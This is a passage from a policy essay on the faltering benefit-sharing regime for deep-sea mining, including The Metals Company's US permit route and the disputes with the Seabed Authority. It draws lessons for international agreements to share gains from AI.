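They have also received no money from seabed mining, because no commercial mining has begun. The Authority has worked on rules for it since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), the July 2026 talks ended without settling how to share the benefits, and the next session is in March 2027. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the Enterprise is still in development,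 44 years after the treaty created it.

A deep-sea mining company needs a country to sponsor it, and sponsors could attract companies with tax exemptions. This problem resembles the one behind the global minimum tax, and it remains unsettled. IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code* describes a proposed charge that would bring a company's total tax up to the level for mines on land, regardless of any exemptions from the sponsor.

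The delay has affected investment too. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, many companies with exploration contracts are spending much less than planned and told the Authority that the missing rules were the reason. A sharing rule with unknown rates may discourage investors as much as a high rate would.

### The American way around the treaty

In 2025, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary for permission under the 1980 law to mine in international waters. Another of its subsidiaries already held a contract from the Authority to explore many of the same areas. The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, warned that mining outside the treaty system would violate international law. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* (2026), explains that much of the treaty is widely accepted as binding custom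 even for countries that have not joined it. Whether that extends to American mining permits is disputed.

On 21 January 2026, the American ocean agency, NOAA, made applying easier with a rule that combined public comment on exploration licences and mining permits (NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining*). The Metals Company applied under the new rule the next day (Reuters' *Deep-sea mining company seeks international permit under new Trump rules* (2026)). In September, conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying the exploration application without releasing the documents behind it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). By November, the company expected a final decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision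 Next Month* (2026)).

Other companies followed. Within about a year and a half, companies had sought or received American rights to about half as much of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone as the Authority had designated for mining activities there over 25 years. Some of these areas overlap areas the Authority had reserved for the benefit of developing countries, as The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports.

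The Authority began an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were breaking their contracts. The subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ruled in July 2026 that it could continue but had to respect their right to a fair process. That same month, the Authority extended one subsidiary's exploration contract by five years because the subsidiary had met the formal conditions for renewal.

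Greenpeace International, which opposes seabed mining, adds that this subsidiary will pay the government of Nauru, the Pacific island state that sponsors it, if the company mines under American law. Nauru would then receive money under a private deal, while the other countries entitled to a share under the treaty might get nothing.

### Why early agreement didn't produce consent

Supporters of early sharing laws hope that people will agree on fair terms before anyone knows who will get rich. In 1982, countries didn't know what the nodules would be worth, but they did know which of them had the ships, money and technology to collect them. The United States expected to be able to mine without the treaty, so the treaty offered it little in return for sharing. Countries negotiating over AI today also know who is likely to gain, because the leading companies are American and Chinese.

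Norway could enforce its early claim to its oil by keeping companies off its continental shelf, but the International Seabed Authority has no navy and can't stop a ship with an American permit. The United States' refusal to join the seabed system also let companies from other countries avoid it, since a Canadian company needed only an American subsidiary to apply outside the system.

It is too early to call the treaty a complete failure, because nobody has mined commercially and the sharing rules have not been tested on large profits. The Metals Company wanted to keep its international contract even while applying for an American permit, which suggests that it still values the Authority's approval. Treaty members might refuse to buy or process metal mined outside the system. The Authority's slowness also suits some of its members, since 46 countries now want a pause in seabed mining for environmental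 reasons.

An agreement on AI would have a better chance if the countries asking for a share controlled something that AI companies needed. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, for example, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. These countries could ask for shares in AI companies, or for payments to poorer countries, in return for continued supply. Their bargaining power would disappear if the United States and China learned to make the machines and chips themselves, so they would have to ask before then.
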